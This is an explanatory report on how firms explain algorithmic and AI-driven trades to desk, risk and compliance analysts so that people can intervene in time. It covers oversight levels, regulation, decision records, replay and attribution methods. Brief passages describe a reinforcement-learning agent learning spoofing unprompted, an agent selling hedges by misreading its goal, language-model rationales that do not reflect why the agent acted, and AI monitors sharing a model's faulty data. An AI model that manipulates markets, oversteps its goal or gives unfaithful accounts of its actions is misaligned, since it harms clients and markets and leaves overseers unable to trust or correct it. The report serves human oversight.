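# Explaining algorithmic trades to analysts for risk management and timely human intervention

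## How automated trading works and who watches it

In algorithmic trading, a computer determines at least one parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. Professionals now normally trade this way. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, calls professional trading without algorithms an exception in its guidance, *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). In the simplest case, the computer only splits up an order that a person has already decided on. Many systems also forecast prices, choose positions and send the orders without a person approving each one.

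People still monitor automated strategies. This report uses "analyst" for anyone on the trading desk, in independent risk or in compliance who does this and can stop a strategy or have it stopped. Stopping a sound strategy costs money, and so does leaving a faulty one running, so the analyst needs to understand roughly why the computer is buying or selling, in time to intervene. An explanation is an account of why a system produced a particular output, in a form that the person responsible can use. It is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. Many explanations sound right but are not faithful, and an analyst who acts on one of these may do worse than an analyst who has no explanation.

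### One trade, from data to execution

Suppose a strategy holds 50,000 shares in a listed brewer, at £10 each. The trade starts with data, such as prices, volumes, the firm's own positions and perhaps news. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets, gives the example of a currency dealer whose system takes in market data, internal exposures, news feeds, central bank data and analysts' reports. A language model reduces the text to a sentiment signal.

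A model uses the data to forecast price moves in basis points (hundredths of one per cent). Suppose it forecasts that the brewer's share price will fall by 4 basis points over the next hour, or 0.4p on a £10 share. The strategy should sell if the cost of selling now and buying back later is 1 basis point, but do nothing if it is 5. It sets a target position, here 20,000 shares, based on the forecast, trading costs and risk limits.

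The gap between the holding and the target becomes the parent order, in this case to sell 30,000 shares. Sending it all at once would push the price down, so an execution algorithm splits it into child orders. One common method tracks the volume-weighted average price, which is the market's average price over a period, with each trade weighted by its size. To stay near that average, the algorithm sells in proportion to expected market volume. If 10 per cent of the hour's expected volume falls in the next six minutes, it schedules 3,000 shares for those six minutes, in lots of a few hundred. A router picks a venue for each lot, automated checks compare the lot's price and size with the firm's limits, and the exchange matches it with a buyer. Each fill changes the position, and the system takes the new position and price as input.

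Errors can be harder to spot once a parent order is split into child orders. If a faulty price feed changed the forecast to a fall of 40 basis points, the parent order might be several times too large, but each child order would still be for a few hundred shares at the market price. Someone watching only the child orders would see nothing unusual. For much the same reason, ESMA expects firms to apply size limits to the parent order as well as to its children.

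European law counts nearly all of this as algorithmic trading. It excludes plain routing and tools that only point a trader to an opportunity, provided the trader then executes without an algorithm. But ESMA considers a trader who clicks "approve" on an order sized by a computer to be engaged in algorithmic trading, because the computer set the quantity.

### What produces the decisions

Four kinds of program produce these decisions, often side by side in one system.

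Fixed rules are instructions that a programmer wrote in advance, such as cancelling a quote if the futures price moves by more than two ticks, or never buying above a set price. They run in microseconds on specialised hardware. An engineer can usually explain an action by identifying the rule that fired and the data that triggered it, though a few hundred interacting rules can still behave in ways that surprise the people who wrote them.

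A supervised forecasting model learns from past examples in which the outcome is known, such as the state of the order book at noon and the price a minute later. These models range from ordinary regression, which FMSB does not count as AI, to deep neural networks. Computing a forecast takes from microseconds to about a second, while the price move it predicts may be seconds or days away. The output is a number, which other code must turn into a trade. These models are comparatively easy to check because anyone can compare that number with the actual price once it is known.

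Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a mapping from market conditions to actions, by rewarding a program for good results over many trials, usually in simulation. A policy for executing a sell order over minutes or hours might choose every few milliseconds or seconds how much to sell and at what price. Its individual actions are harder to explain because each makes sense only in view of the reward over the whole order. In a hypothetical case from FMSB, two dealers let such agents quote prices in corporate bonds, and one agent treats a price move caused by its own orders as a new signal and trades faster. An agent might also learn, without anyone programming it to, to place large orders on the other side of the book and quickly cancel them, because this raises its chance of a fill. This is spoofing, a form of market manipulation. *AI in Capital Markets*, from the Dutch markets regulator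 AFM, lists harm from self-learning trading algorithms among the risks at the execution stage.

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model plans a task in steps, calls tools such as a search engine or a pricing library, and chooses each next step based on the results. One step can take a second or much longer, and a whole task can take minutes or hours, so these agents suit decisions made over hours or days, such as researching a company or proposing a change to a portfolio. In FMSB's currency example, this delay is the stated reason for keeping the language model's output several steps away from the market. An agent can also write a rationale, which is an explanation of its own action in ordinary English. A rationale is convenient for an analyst but can mislead, because fluent writing is no evidence that the explanation reflects why the agent acted.

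Trading speed affects what an explanation can be used for. Nobody can review an order that leaves in twenty microseconds. At that speed, the analyst decides whether the strategy should keep trading, and an explanation that covers the last few thousand orders is more useful than an account of any one of them. When an agent proposes a portfolio change on Tuesday for trading on Wednesday, a person has time to read and check the reasons for that one decision.

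### Who watches, and what they can stop

Firms divide the watching differently. A common arrangement looks like this:

| Who | What they see | What they may stop |
|---|---|---|
| Trader | Forecasts, positions, orders and profit of their own strategies, plus the market itself | Their own strategies and orders |
| Real-time monitor | Live orders, message rates and alerts across many strategies, usually little of the models | A strategy that misbehaves, under the firm's procedure |
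| Independent risk | Exposure, losses and use of limits across desks | A strategy or a whole desk, by suspending it or cutting its limits |
| Compliance | Patterns of orders and cancellations that may amount to market abuse, and the documents on each algorithm | Conduct that may break the rules, directly or through whoever holds the kill switch |

Three controls recur in their work. A soft block is a warning that holds an order until a trader overrides it. A hard block is a limit that rejects an order and that the trader cannot override. A kill switch, or "kill functionality" in European rules, cancels all unexecuted orders of a strategy, a trader or a firm at once. ESMA wants trading, risk and compliance staff to set the limits together, since traders know the market and the business need, risk managers know how much the firm can afford to lose, and compliance officers know the law.

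The trader knows the model best but also has the most to gain from keeping it running. The risk officer has no such interest and can overrule the trader, but may see only that a position has doubled in ten minutes, which could mean either a brilliant trade or a broken data feed. This gap in knowledge is much of the reason to explain algorithmic trades. If only the trader, whose bonus depends on the strategy, can say why it is selling, the risk officer has to rely on the trader's account and cannot check the strategy very independently.

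### Four levels of human involvement

Securities regulators have started to use a shared set of terms to ask how closely a person should be involved in each decision. On 25 May 2026 their worldwide body, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), published a toolkit for supervising AI in capital markets. The toolkit applies to everything from traditional machine learning to agents, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026). Its tools are non-binding and non-prescriptive, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026).

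The toolkit distinguishes four levels of human oversight, according to ipushpull's *What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms*. The wording below follows ipushpull, a software vendor whose product has a slider with the same four settings. The trading examples are added for illustration.

- **Human in control.** A person decides everything and AI plays no active part. A trader studies the brewer's accounts, picks a quantity and types in the order.
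- **Human in the loop.** AI acts, but a person approves at each gate. The strategy proposes to sell 30,000 shares, and nothing leaves until the trader confirms.
- **Human on the loop.** AI runs the process while a person monitors it and can step in. The execution algorithm sends child orders all afternoon, and a monitor with a stop button watches the screen.
- **Human out of the loop.** AI acts with nobody reviewing it in real time. An agent rebalances a portfolio overnight, and the desk finds out in the morning.

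A trader may approve a parent order and then only supervise its hundred child orders, so one trade can involve two levels of oversight. Asking which level applies to each stage of trading is therefore more useful than asking which applies to the whole firm. ipushpull makes a similar point about workflows, and adds that no large institution lets agents run live trading risk with humans out of the loop. How much protection human approval gives is disputed, although it looks like the safe choice on this scale.

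### What the law asks about understanding the algorithm

European law comes closest to requiring firms to explain their algorithms. RTS 6, the EU technical standard that the UK has kept in its own rules, covers the controls of firms that trade by algorithm. Article 2 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how their firm's trading systems and algorithms work, and to stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical detail. ESMA infers from this that the systems "should be explainable", and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions.

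Article 2 on its face asks for a general understanding, and ESMA makes a large inference in reading it as a call for explainability. A compliance officer can understand in general what goes into a neural network, what comes out, what data it learned from and when it tends to fail, while nobody at the firm can explain why it forecast a fall at 10.42. ESMA (2026) calls the briefing a non-binding tool. A supervisor may well ask a firm how it meets the expectation, for instance when reviewing the annual validation that RTS 6 requires, but the text does not require a reason for each trade.

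The EU's AI Act adds little for now. Its heaviest duties apply to uses it classes as high-risk. ESMA noted in February 2026 that these do not include AI-based algorithmic trading, although the list is reviewed every year. Lighter transparency duties can apply to systems that interact directly with people, but a program that sends orders to an exchange does not do this.

In the United States, by contrast, the Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires a broker with access to an exchange to maintain risk controls that stop orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or look erroneous. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over them. The rule does not require an explanation of the model behind an order, so in principle a broker could comply while using a model that nobody understands, provided the limits around the model work.

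In India, a February 2025 circular from the securities regulator, SEBI, on algorithmic trading by retail investors distinguishes "white box" algorithms, whose logic is disclosed and replicable, from "black box" ones, whose logic the user does not know and cannot reproduce. Black-box algorithms are allowed, but their provider must register as a research analyst, keep a research report on each algorithm, and register an algorithm again if its logic changes. A supervisor can learn from the report what the provider meant the algorithm to do, which may differ from what it did on a given day.

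FMSB would put less weight on explanation than ESMA does. It expects practical limits on how far complex models can be interpreted, and would rather firms monitor outputs and put independent controls around the model. It argues that a firm can check afterwards whether a price forecast was accurate, even if nobody can tell how much each factor contributed to it. That is true, and a size limit works whether or not anyone understands the model. But the accuracy of a one-hour forecast is known only at the end of the hour, when the order has filled, which is too late for an analyst who must decide ten minutes in whether to let the order continue. FMSB is also a body of market participants, who would bear the cost of any stricter duty.

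### How far AI trades on its own today

The available evidence suggests that AI has not gone very far towards choosing what to buy or sell without supervision. FMSB reported in February 2026 that its members use AI mostly in small modules of larger systems, such as a liquidity estimate or a price prediction, and that human traders keep the power to intervene. It knew of no fully autonomous AI in wholesale markets and no generative AI in direct trading applications. FMSB based these findings on discussions with practitioners, not a survey, and firms have little reason to tell an industry body about their boldest experiments. In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England also said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though "that could change quickly" (Breeden, 2026). She relied on the FMSB review for her account of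 current use, so the two sources count as one piece of evidence.

Separate evidence comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority and published on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main figures. Of 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire with its detailed questions on agents. Among those 105:

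- 80 per cent had deployed AI agents, and the same share used agents to support decisions;
- 46 per cent had agents that could act within predefined rules;
- 22 per cent had agents that needed human approval for certain actions;
- 2 per cent, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy.

At most 9 per cent expected to use agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades, even counting plans for the coming year.

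The respondents include banks and insurers as well as investment firms, so the 9 per cent is not a share of trading firms. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe the participants and not the whole sector. Counting firms also gives each one equal weight, although the ten largest users accounted for 43 per cent of all the AI systems reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The figures on autonomy cover only agents, leaving out the forecasting models and execution algorithms that already send orders without anyone approving each one.

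In July and August 2026, Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and 78 of their licensed affiliates. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that 30 per cent of the institutions used AI agents, some of them for trading-related activities. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. That would still allow a computer to set the time, price and size of every order those firms send.

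Understanding of these systems may be scarcer than supervision of them. In the Bank's 2024 survey, nearly half of the firms using AI said they only partly understood it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. In the 2026 survey, outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the systems that firms rated most important. 凤凰网 reports that 24 per cent of firms claimed a deep understanding of such third-party systems and 81 per cent relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. These figures cover all of finance, including lending and insurance, and trading desks may understand their systems better. ESMA still requires a firm that buys in a trading algorithm to maintain its own adequate understanding of the algorithm's design, testing and operation.

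## Deciding what must be explained, and recording it

### The response-time budget

An explanation can help to stop a faulty strategy only if the analyst has time to absorb it before the losses become unacceptable. A firm can work out in advance whether there will be time. It divides the loss it is willing to bear by the rate at which the strategy would lose money if it went wrong. The result has to exceed the time that five steps take together:

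tolerable loss ÷ loss rate > time to alert + notice + understand + decide + act

Suppose a faulty strategy keeps buying and selling shares for no benefit. It trades $2 million a second at a cost of 5 basis points, so it loses $1,000 a second. If the firm can bear a loss of $250,000, it has 250 seconds to stop the strategy. Say the software raises an alert after 5 seconds, and the person monitoring it takes 30 seconds to notice the alert, 60 to understand the problem, 45 to decide what to do and 10 to act. The firm has then lost $150,000 in 150 seconds, and had 100 seconds left before reaching its limit.

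At ten times the trading rate, the loss is $10,000 a second and the firm has only 25 seconds. The monitor would not notice the alert until second 35. Even if she understood the explanation instantly, the other steps would take 90 seconds. At this speed a machine has to stop the trading, and people use the explanation afterwards to review what happened and decide whether to restart.

Better explanations help between these extremes. If the human steps take 150 seconds, people can handle losses of up to about $1,670 a second. A clearer display that cut the time to understand from 60 seconds to 20 would raise that limit to about $2,270 a second, an increase of a little over a third.

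These times are illustrative, and a firm has to measure its own. It also has to guess the loss rate for a fault it has never seen. The prudent guess is the worst rate that its trading limits allow, since a cap on the value of orders sent per second also roughly caps how fast a strategy can lose money. After the orders stop, the firm still holds what the strategy has bought. If it expects to lose $60,000 selling those holdings, only $190,000 is left for the response, which cuts the time to 190 seconds and the margin to 40 seconds.

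### What the explanation is for

The budget leads to three uses of explanation, which differ in how much time the analyst has and how many orders the explanation must cover.

When an analyst must approve a trade before it is made, it cannot yet be losing money, so the time she has depends on how fast the forecast loses its value. A forecast for the next hour can usually wait three minutes. She needs the reasons for that particular trade, and above all any reason to doubt it, such as a forecast that relies mostly on one input.

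In live supervision, the strategy is already trading and the analyst decides whether it should continue, so she needs a short account of what has changed across many orders. RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function to monitor trading in real time, and ESMA does not accept the head of the trading desk as independent. Two people who know very different amounts about the model therefore have to understand the same explanation at about the same time.

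Later review can take hours or months, and the explanation can be as long as the question requires. The reviewer may be deciding whether to restart a strategy that a machine stopped. Meanwhile, the idle strategy earns nothing and may leave a position unhedged. Reviews may become more frequent in the UK. According to Legal 500, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) confirmed in October 2026 that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses, which a firm can hardly report if it cannot reconstruct them.

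In all three uses the analyst needs to know whether the fault lies in the data, the model, the limits, the execution or the market, because the remedies differ:

| Where the fault lies | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A price feed freezes and the strategy trades on old prices | Cut off the feed or switch to another |
| Model | A retrained model makes wild forecasts from correct data | Return to the previous version |
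| Limits | Someone enters a limit in shares that should be in pounds | Correct it, with risk and compliance involved |
| Execution | An algorithm resends child orders that have already filled | Cancel the child orders and stop that algorithm |
| Market | The price drops sharply on real news | Possibly none, or a smaller position |

If a firm blames the model when the real fault is a frozen price feed, going back to last week's model won't fix it, and the strategy will start losing money again as soon as it restarts. An execution algorithm caught in a loop can also send child orders that total far more than the parent order, so ESMA expects firms to check their cumulative size against the parent order.

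An analyst can stop a strategy before she knows what is wrong with it, and in an emergency she often should. Once she has a diagnosis, she can decide how much to leave switched off. ESMA mentions measures that cover an algorithm in a single instrument, in one market or for one client, as well as measures that cover the whole algorithm. An analyst who knows only that something is wrong has to act against the whole algorithm.

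### Whether a person should approve each trade

In 2026, several officials questioned relying on approval by a person, which IOSCO calls human in the loop. Industry participants told the Bank of England in February that this approach was breaking down as firms used more AI (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*). In May, executives of the Bank and of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, suggested that keeping overall accountability mattered more (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). In the speech quoted earlier, Breeden doubted that firms could count on a person to approve everything an agent does.

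If an agent proposes 300 trades a day and a proper check takes three minutes, the checks take 15 hours a day. A firm could hire two people to do nothing else, but it would more likely give the job to one person who already has another. She would start to approve trades without reading the reasons, so the firm would have a signature on every trade but very little actual review.

The FSB accepted much of this in its June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the draft conceded that continuous human monitoring of individual agent decisions becomes impractical, and recommended adding AI that monitors other AI. A monitoring model can keep up with a trading model, but whether it catches the errors a person would catch depends on what data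 it uses. If both models take the date of a news story from the same faulty field, the monitor will pass every trade that the fault produces.

Officials at the European Banking Authority (EBA) sound more demanding. Ruta Merkeviciute, its head of digital finance, wants people to check results at many points in a chain of AI processes, not only at the end, according to The Business Times' *Bank CEOs' AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*. She argues that more complex models need more human control, so that a bank can explain outcomes to its regulator. Her colleague Alain Otaegui wants banks to keep at least a minimum of "human on the loop". Their examples were credit assessments, identity checks and fraud detection, where a decision can usually wait a few minutes, so their remarks are weak evidence about trading.

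The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Breeden objects to relying on a person for *all* of an agent's actions, and Otaegui's minimum is supervision, which does not require advance approval. A trading firm must still decide which actions need approval, and neither Breeden nor Otaegui specifies them.

The FSB's final report, published on 15 October 2026, is not binding and leaves the choice to firms. It recommends clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to The AZB's *FSB Calls for Stronger Human Oversight of Agentic AI in Financial Sector*. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the intensity of oversight should depend on how material and risky the use is, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is. This gives firms a commercial reason to care about explainability,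 since a system that nobody can explain will need more people to watch it. InfoCom adds that firms should choose more explainable systems where appropriate and feasible, or else consider compensating controls.

There is a good case for having people review trades that are slow or large. If a fund plans to hold a position for six weeks, a ten-minute delay costs it almost nothing. Very large trades are rare enough that one reviewer can read the reasons for all of them, and they are hard to reverse because selling a large position moves the price. A person may also catch mistakes that no size limit would. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the FSB dropped its earlier advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and now warns that they "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. If an agent told to reduce risk sells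 the fund's hedges because they look volatile, the order might be well within every limit, but a portfolio manager would see the mistake at once. All this assumes that reviewers find errors when they have time to look, which needs to be tested.

Order size should not be the only trigger for human review. A rule that sends only orders above £5 million to a person would miss a small order placed for a bad reason, even if the same reason affected hundreds of others. A firm could also require review of any order whose forecast depends mostly on one news item. The system would then have to calculate each input's contribution to the forecast before sending the order.

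### What to record

Explanations for any of these uses have to start from a decision record. This record stores the inputs, model version, output, limits and order identifiers that let someone reconstruct a trade. The system has to write it when it makes the decision, because prices, positions and parameters soon change and nobody can reliably recover the old values.

Take the brewer strategy again, which on a normal morning forecasts a fall of 4 basis points and sells 30,000 of its 50,000 shares. Now suppose that three days ago a news agency reported that the brewer was recalling a contaminated beer. The share price fell that day and has since settled. This morning the agency corrects a spelling mistake and sends the article out again with a new timestamp. The strategy treats it as fresh news, forecasts a fall of 10 basis points and sells all 50,000 shares. A useful record of that decision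 might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Strategy and decision number | Brewer strategy, decision 88213 |
| Time of decision | 10:42:00.120 |
| Share price | £10.00, age 0.02 seconds |
| Position | 50,000 shares, age 0.1 seconds |
| News sentiment | −0.8 on a scale from −1 to +1 |
| Age of the news, as the model used it | 30 seconds |
| Firm first received near-identical text | Three days earlier |
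| Model and parameters | Version 7.3, with a fingerprint of the parameter file |
| Output | Forecast of −10 basis points over one hour, target position 0 |
| Active limits on a parent order | Soft block at 60,000 shares, hard block at 100,000, neither reached |
| Approval or override | None |
| Parent order | P-551, sell 50,000 |
| Child orders | P-551-1, sell 300 at 10:42:01.004, and so on |

Most of these entries look harmless, and the order is below both limits. The problem shows only in the two entries for the age of the news, which differ by three days.

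Firms often store the value of an input without its age. In this case the value was correct, because the article was about a recall and was negative. A general warning about old data would not necessarily help. ESMA expects such warnings even of firms that do not trade by algorithm, but they normally check whether a feed is still delivering, and this one was. The record therefore needs the time the supplier put on the item, the time the firm received it and, for text, the time the firm first received substantially the same words.

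Timestamps from different servers show the order of events reliably only if the servers' clocks agree. Suppose the clock on the server that receives news is 5 milliseconds ahead of the clock on the server that makes forecasts. A news item that arrives 2 milliseconds before a forecast will appear to arrive 3 milliseconds after it, and an investigator will wrongly conclude that the model could not have used it. The clocks have to agree more closely than the shortest gap between events that someone may need to put in order. Agreement to within a tenth of a second would be enough for the brewer, but a strategy that reacts in twenty microseconds needs far closer agreement.

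The record needs a fingerprint of the parameters as well as their version number. A fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. People forget to update version numbers, and occasionally they leave them unchanged on purpose. A fingerprint of the parameters the model actually loaded shows the change in either case, provided the people who can change the parameters cannot also edit the record.

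The record should show each limit's value at the time of the decision, because someone may have raised it since. These entries also let a firm count how often each limit triggers, which ESMA expects it to do. The identifiers connect the decision to everything that follows from it. ESMA points out that supervisors must be able to link disorderly or abusive trading to a specific strategy, which is difficult when a firm runs several algorithms at once. If two strategies sell the brewer's shares at 10:42 and the child orders do not carry their parent order's number, nobody can be certain which strategy moved the price.

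A complete record can take up a lot of space. A fast strategy that makes 10,000 forecasts a second from 200 inputs of 8 bytes each produces 16 megabytes a second, or roughly 490 gigabytes over a trading day of eight and a half hours. Engineers can avoid storing most of this by storing the market feed once and noting in each record the last message the model had processed. This is sensible as long as they keep the feed exactly as it arrived, because the supplier's historical data may include corrected prices that the model never had.

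### Why the firm must be able to replay a trade

A trade is replayable if an engineer can run the recorded version of the model on the recorded inputs and get the recorded output. For the brewer, the replay again gives a forecast of −10 basis points. The engineer then changes one input, the age of the news, from 30 seconds to three days. The forecast becomes −4 basis points and the order shrinks to 30,000 shares. The stale item therefore added 6 basis points to the forecast fall and 20,000 shares to the order.

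Without the replay, an analyst could not tell whether the very negative news or a jump in trading volume at 10:41 had made the order unusually large. The replay settles this and also helps to locate the fault. The model worked as its builders intended, given what it received, the limits worked, and the child orders added up to the parent, which leaves the data as the source of the fault. The share price had hardly moved in the 30 seconds after the apparently dramatic announcement, which also suggests that other traders already knew about it.

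The extra 20,000 shares were worth £200,000, so at 5 basis points the mistake cost about £100. That is a small loss, but the same feed may supply news on several hundred other companies, and an agency that re-sends one corrected article will re-send others. Because the cause is clear, the firm has a chance to fix the fault before it becomes expensive.

If replaying a trade with the same inputs and version gives −7 instead of −10, the output depended on something outside the record, perhaps a random number, a model that updates itself between decisions, or a parameter that someone changed without issuing a new version. Engineers should allow a small tolerance, because some computers add numbers in a different order on each run, which causes tiny differences. A firm that replays a sample of its trades every night can find gaps in its records before it has to explain an incident to its regulator.

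Language-model agents are harder to replay because they choose their words partly at random, and because an outside supplier may change or withdraw the model. The firm should store the full text the agent received, the result of each tool it called and everything it wrote. An engineer who still has access to the same model can then run the task 50 times and count how often the agent proposes the same trade. If it does so in 48 runs, the proposal probably reflects something stable in the inputs and the model, but if it does so in only 20, the trade was partly due to chance, whatever reasons the agent gave.

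Even with unlimited storage, replay can reproduce only the strategy's decision, not how the market would have responded to a different order. If the strategy had sold 30,000 shares, other traders would have seen different orders and prices would have moved differently. The engineer can state exactly how the order would have changed, but she can only estimate what the mistake cost.

### Which changes need a new test

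A replay is easier to interpret if the firm knows what changed before the fault appeared. The rules on testing require much of the same information. Firms must retest an algorithm after each material change, which ESMA defines as any modification that may alter its behaviour, its risk profile or its compliance with the rules. They must also timestamp, approve and record every such change. ESMA gives six types, and says the list is not exhaustive:

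- decision rules, such as how the algorithm sets price, timing or quantity;
- execution, including order types, the slicing of orders and routing;
- scope, when the firm uses the algorithm for new instruments, venues or asset classes;
- risk controls, such as thresholds, alert triggers or the logic of the kill switch;
- outside dependencies, such as a new supplier or data feed, or changes to trading systems or market access;
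- adaptive parts, when the firm retrains or modifies a machine-learning component.

ESMA says only that it would be good practice to *consider* retesting after the changes on this list. Even so, a firm that retrains a model every night should expect a supervisor to ask what tests it runs each time.

The list also covers only what the firm or its suppliers change on purpose. In the brewer example, the firm did nothing, and the news agency merely corrected a typo. PYMNTS reports an FSB warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change when they get access to new tools or receive new prompts. Under ESMA's broad definition, a rewritten prompt could well be a material change, even though it looks like editing a document. The version field in an agent's decision record should therefore cover its prompt and list of tools as well as the model.

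ESMA warns that a series of minor recalibrations can accumulate into a material change in a model's output that nobody has tested. Suppose a weekly recalibration raises the weight on news by 2 per cent, and the firm retests only after a change of more than 5 per cent. No single change reaches the threshold, but after a year the weight is 2.8 times what it was. If the firm instead compares each new version with the last one it *tested*, the change passes the threshold in the third week. Comparing outputs is better still, since a small change in a parameter sometimes has a large effect on orders. With replayable records, the firm can do this routinely by running the tested version and the new one on last month's decisions and measuring how many orders differ, and by how much.

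### The changes at Two Sigma

When people can change a model's live parameters without approval, they can alter a firm's investment decisions, as happened at Two Sigma, a large New York investment manager that trades on computer models. In a January 2025 order, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that one employee had made unauthorised changes to 14 of the firm's models between November 2021 and August 2023. He altered parameters meant to keep a model's forecasts from duplicating those of the firm's other models. As a result, Two Sigma made investment decisions for its clients that it would not otherwise have made.

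Many employees at Two Sigma could write to the database that held the parameters, and some had recognised the danger by March 2019. According to the SEC, the firm did not deal with it until August 2023. Some client funds did better than they would have with the approved parameters and others did worse, and the firm repaid about $165 million to those that lost out. It also agreed to civil penalties of $90 million, which covered a separate breach of whistleblower rules as well. It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

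Spread evenly over those 21 months, $165 million is roughly $375,000 per trading day, enough to exhaust the $250,000 limit in the earlier calculation before the end of each day. But the response-time budget depends on somebody seeing a loss, and here the harm was the difference between what the funds earned and what they would have earned with the approved parameters. A fund can make money all year and still suffer this harm, so a loss limit might not trigger. Comparing the parameters each model had loaded with those the firm had approved every day could have revealed the first change within a day, even if every fund was making a profit.

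## Explaining a model's forecast

The engineer who replayed the brewer trade found the fault by changing the age of the news. An analyst who doesn't yet know where to look needs to see which inputs produced the forecast. The firm can show her by using a model simple enough to read, or by calculating an explanation after an opaque model has made its forecast.

### Readable models and opaque ones

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. If the weight on momentum is 0.5 and the share has fallen by 4 basis points, momentum adds 2 basis points to the forecast fall. An additive model uses a curve for each input instead of a weight, and a small decision tree reaches its forecast through a few yes-or-no questions. The calculation in each of these models is also its explanation, so the explanation is faithful and takes no extra time. Before trading starts, risk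 staff can also work out what the model will forecast if an input is ten times its usual size.

In *Explainable AI in Finance*, a report for the CFA Institute, Wilson (2025) calls this built-in explainability. She contrasts it with after-the-fact methods, which in effect use a second model to explain the first and can therefore be wrong even when the first is right.

Simple models are not always readable, though. A linear model with 400 inputs is hard to follow, particularly if two of them are near-duplicates with weights of +50 and −49. Even a short formula will contain a number that nobody can fully explain if one of its inputs is a news sentiment score from a language model.

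People usually justify opaque models by saying they forecast better. *Explainable AI for Financial Risk Management* (Bowden, Cummins and colleagues, 2024) calls the trade-off between performance and explainability inevitable, but the evidence from trading is more mixed. *Black-box model risk in finance* (Cohen, Snow and Szpruch, 2021) describes a test of hedging, where a trader holds shares to offset the risk of an option. A textbook formula gives the number of shares. When the trader adjusted the hedge daily, a fixed rule of holding 0.9 times that number for options to buy and 1.1 times for options to sell beat 14 of 16 models, including every neural network. The test ignored trading costs, and Cohen and colleagues caution that the result may not extend to a large basket of options.

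*Interpretable Factor Decomposition for Decision Intelligence in Large-Scale Financial Markets* (Han, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison closer to the brewer strategy. It tested two models that forecast which Chinese shares would beat the median return over the next month: logistic regression, which is readable, and XGBoost, which added up 200 small trees. The probability of ranking a random winner above a random loser was 0.546 for the regression and 0.547 for XGBoost; guessing would give 0.5. But buying the top fifth of shares and selling the bottom fifth earned 1.92 per cent a month with the regression and 2.38 per cent with XGBoost, before costs. The Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to its variability, was 1.34 for the regression and 2.23 for XGBoost.

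Han and colleagues closed most of this gap by changing how they built the portfolio. When they ranked shares within each industry, the regression's Sharpe ratio rose to 1.98. They report no such figure for XGBoost, which might have improved too. A firm should compare models by what they earn after costs, since models with almost equal accuracy can differ widely in profit. It makes sense to build the readable model first and adopt the opaque one only if its extra profit covers the cost of the extra supervision.

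An opaque model can also help design a readable one. *Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics* (2026) starts with a neural network that forecasts prices and trading volumes, and uses attributions to move towards a model with a few readable parameters. In the network's forecasts, buying tends to follow buying if the last trade left the price unchanged, but this effect weakens or reverses if the price moved. A risk officer can compare such a pattern with what she knows about the market.

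### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

An attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. The most common kind uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted it to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP.

The brewer model has three inputs: momentum (M), the recent price trend; order-book imbalance (I), the surplus of waiting sell orders over buy orders; and news (N). When M and I are at their usual values and there is no recent news, the model forecasts a fall of 1 basis point, which is the baseline. On the morning of the stale article, it forecasts a fall of 10 basis points, leaving 9 to explain.

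The software runs the model with every combination of inputs, setting some to this morning's values and leaving the rest at the baseline. The letter v stands for the resulting forecast fall beyond the baseline, in basis points:

| Inputs at this morning's values | v |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| M | 2 |
| I | 1 |
| N | 0 |
| M and I | 3 |
| M and N | 8 |
| I and N | 1 |
| M, I and N | 9 |

News has no effect alone because this model reacts to bad news only when the price is already falling. With momentum present, news adds 6. Its contribution therefore depends on which inputs came before it, and the Shapley value averages over every possible order:

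| Order of introduction | M adds | I adds | N adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, I, N | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| M, N, I | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| I, M, N | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| I, N, M | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| N, M, I | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| N, I, M | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **5** | **1** | **3** |

The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For an input i among n inputs, it takes every group S that does not contain i:

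value of i = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

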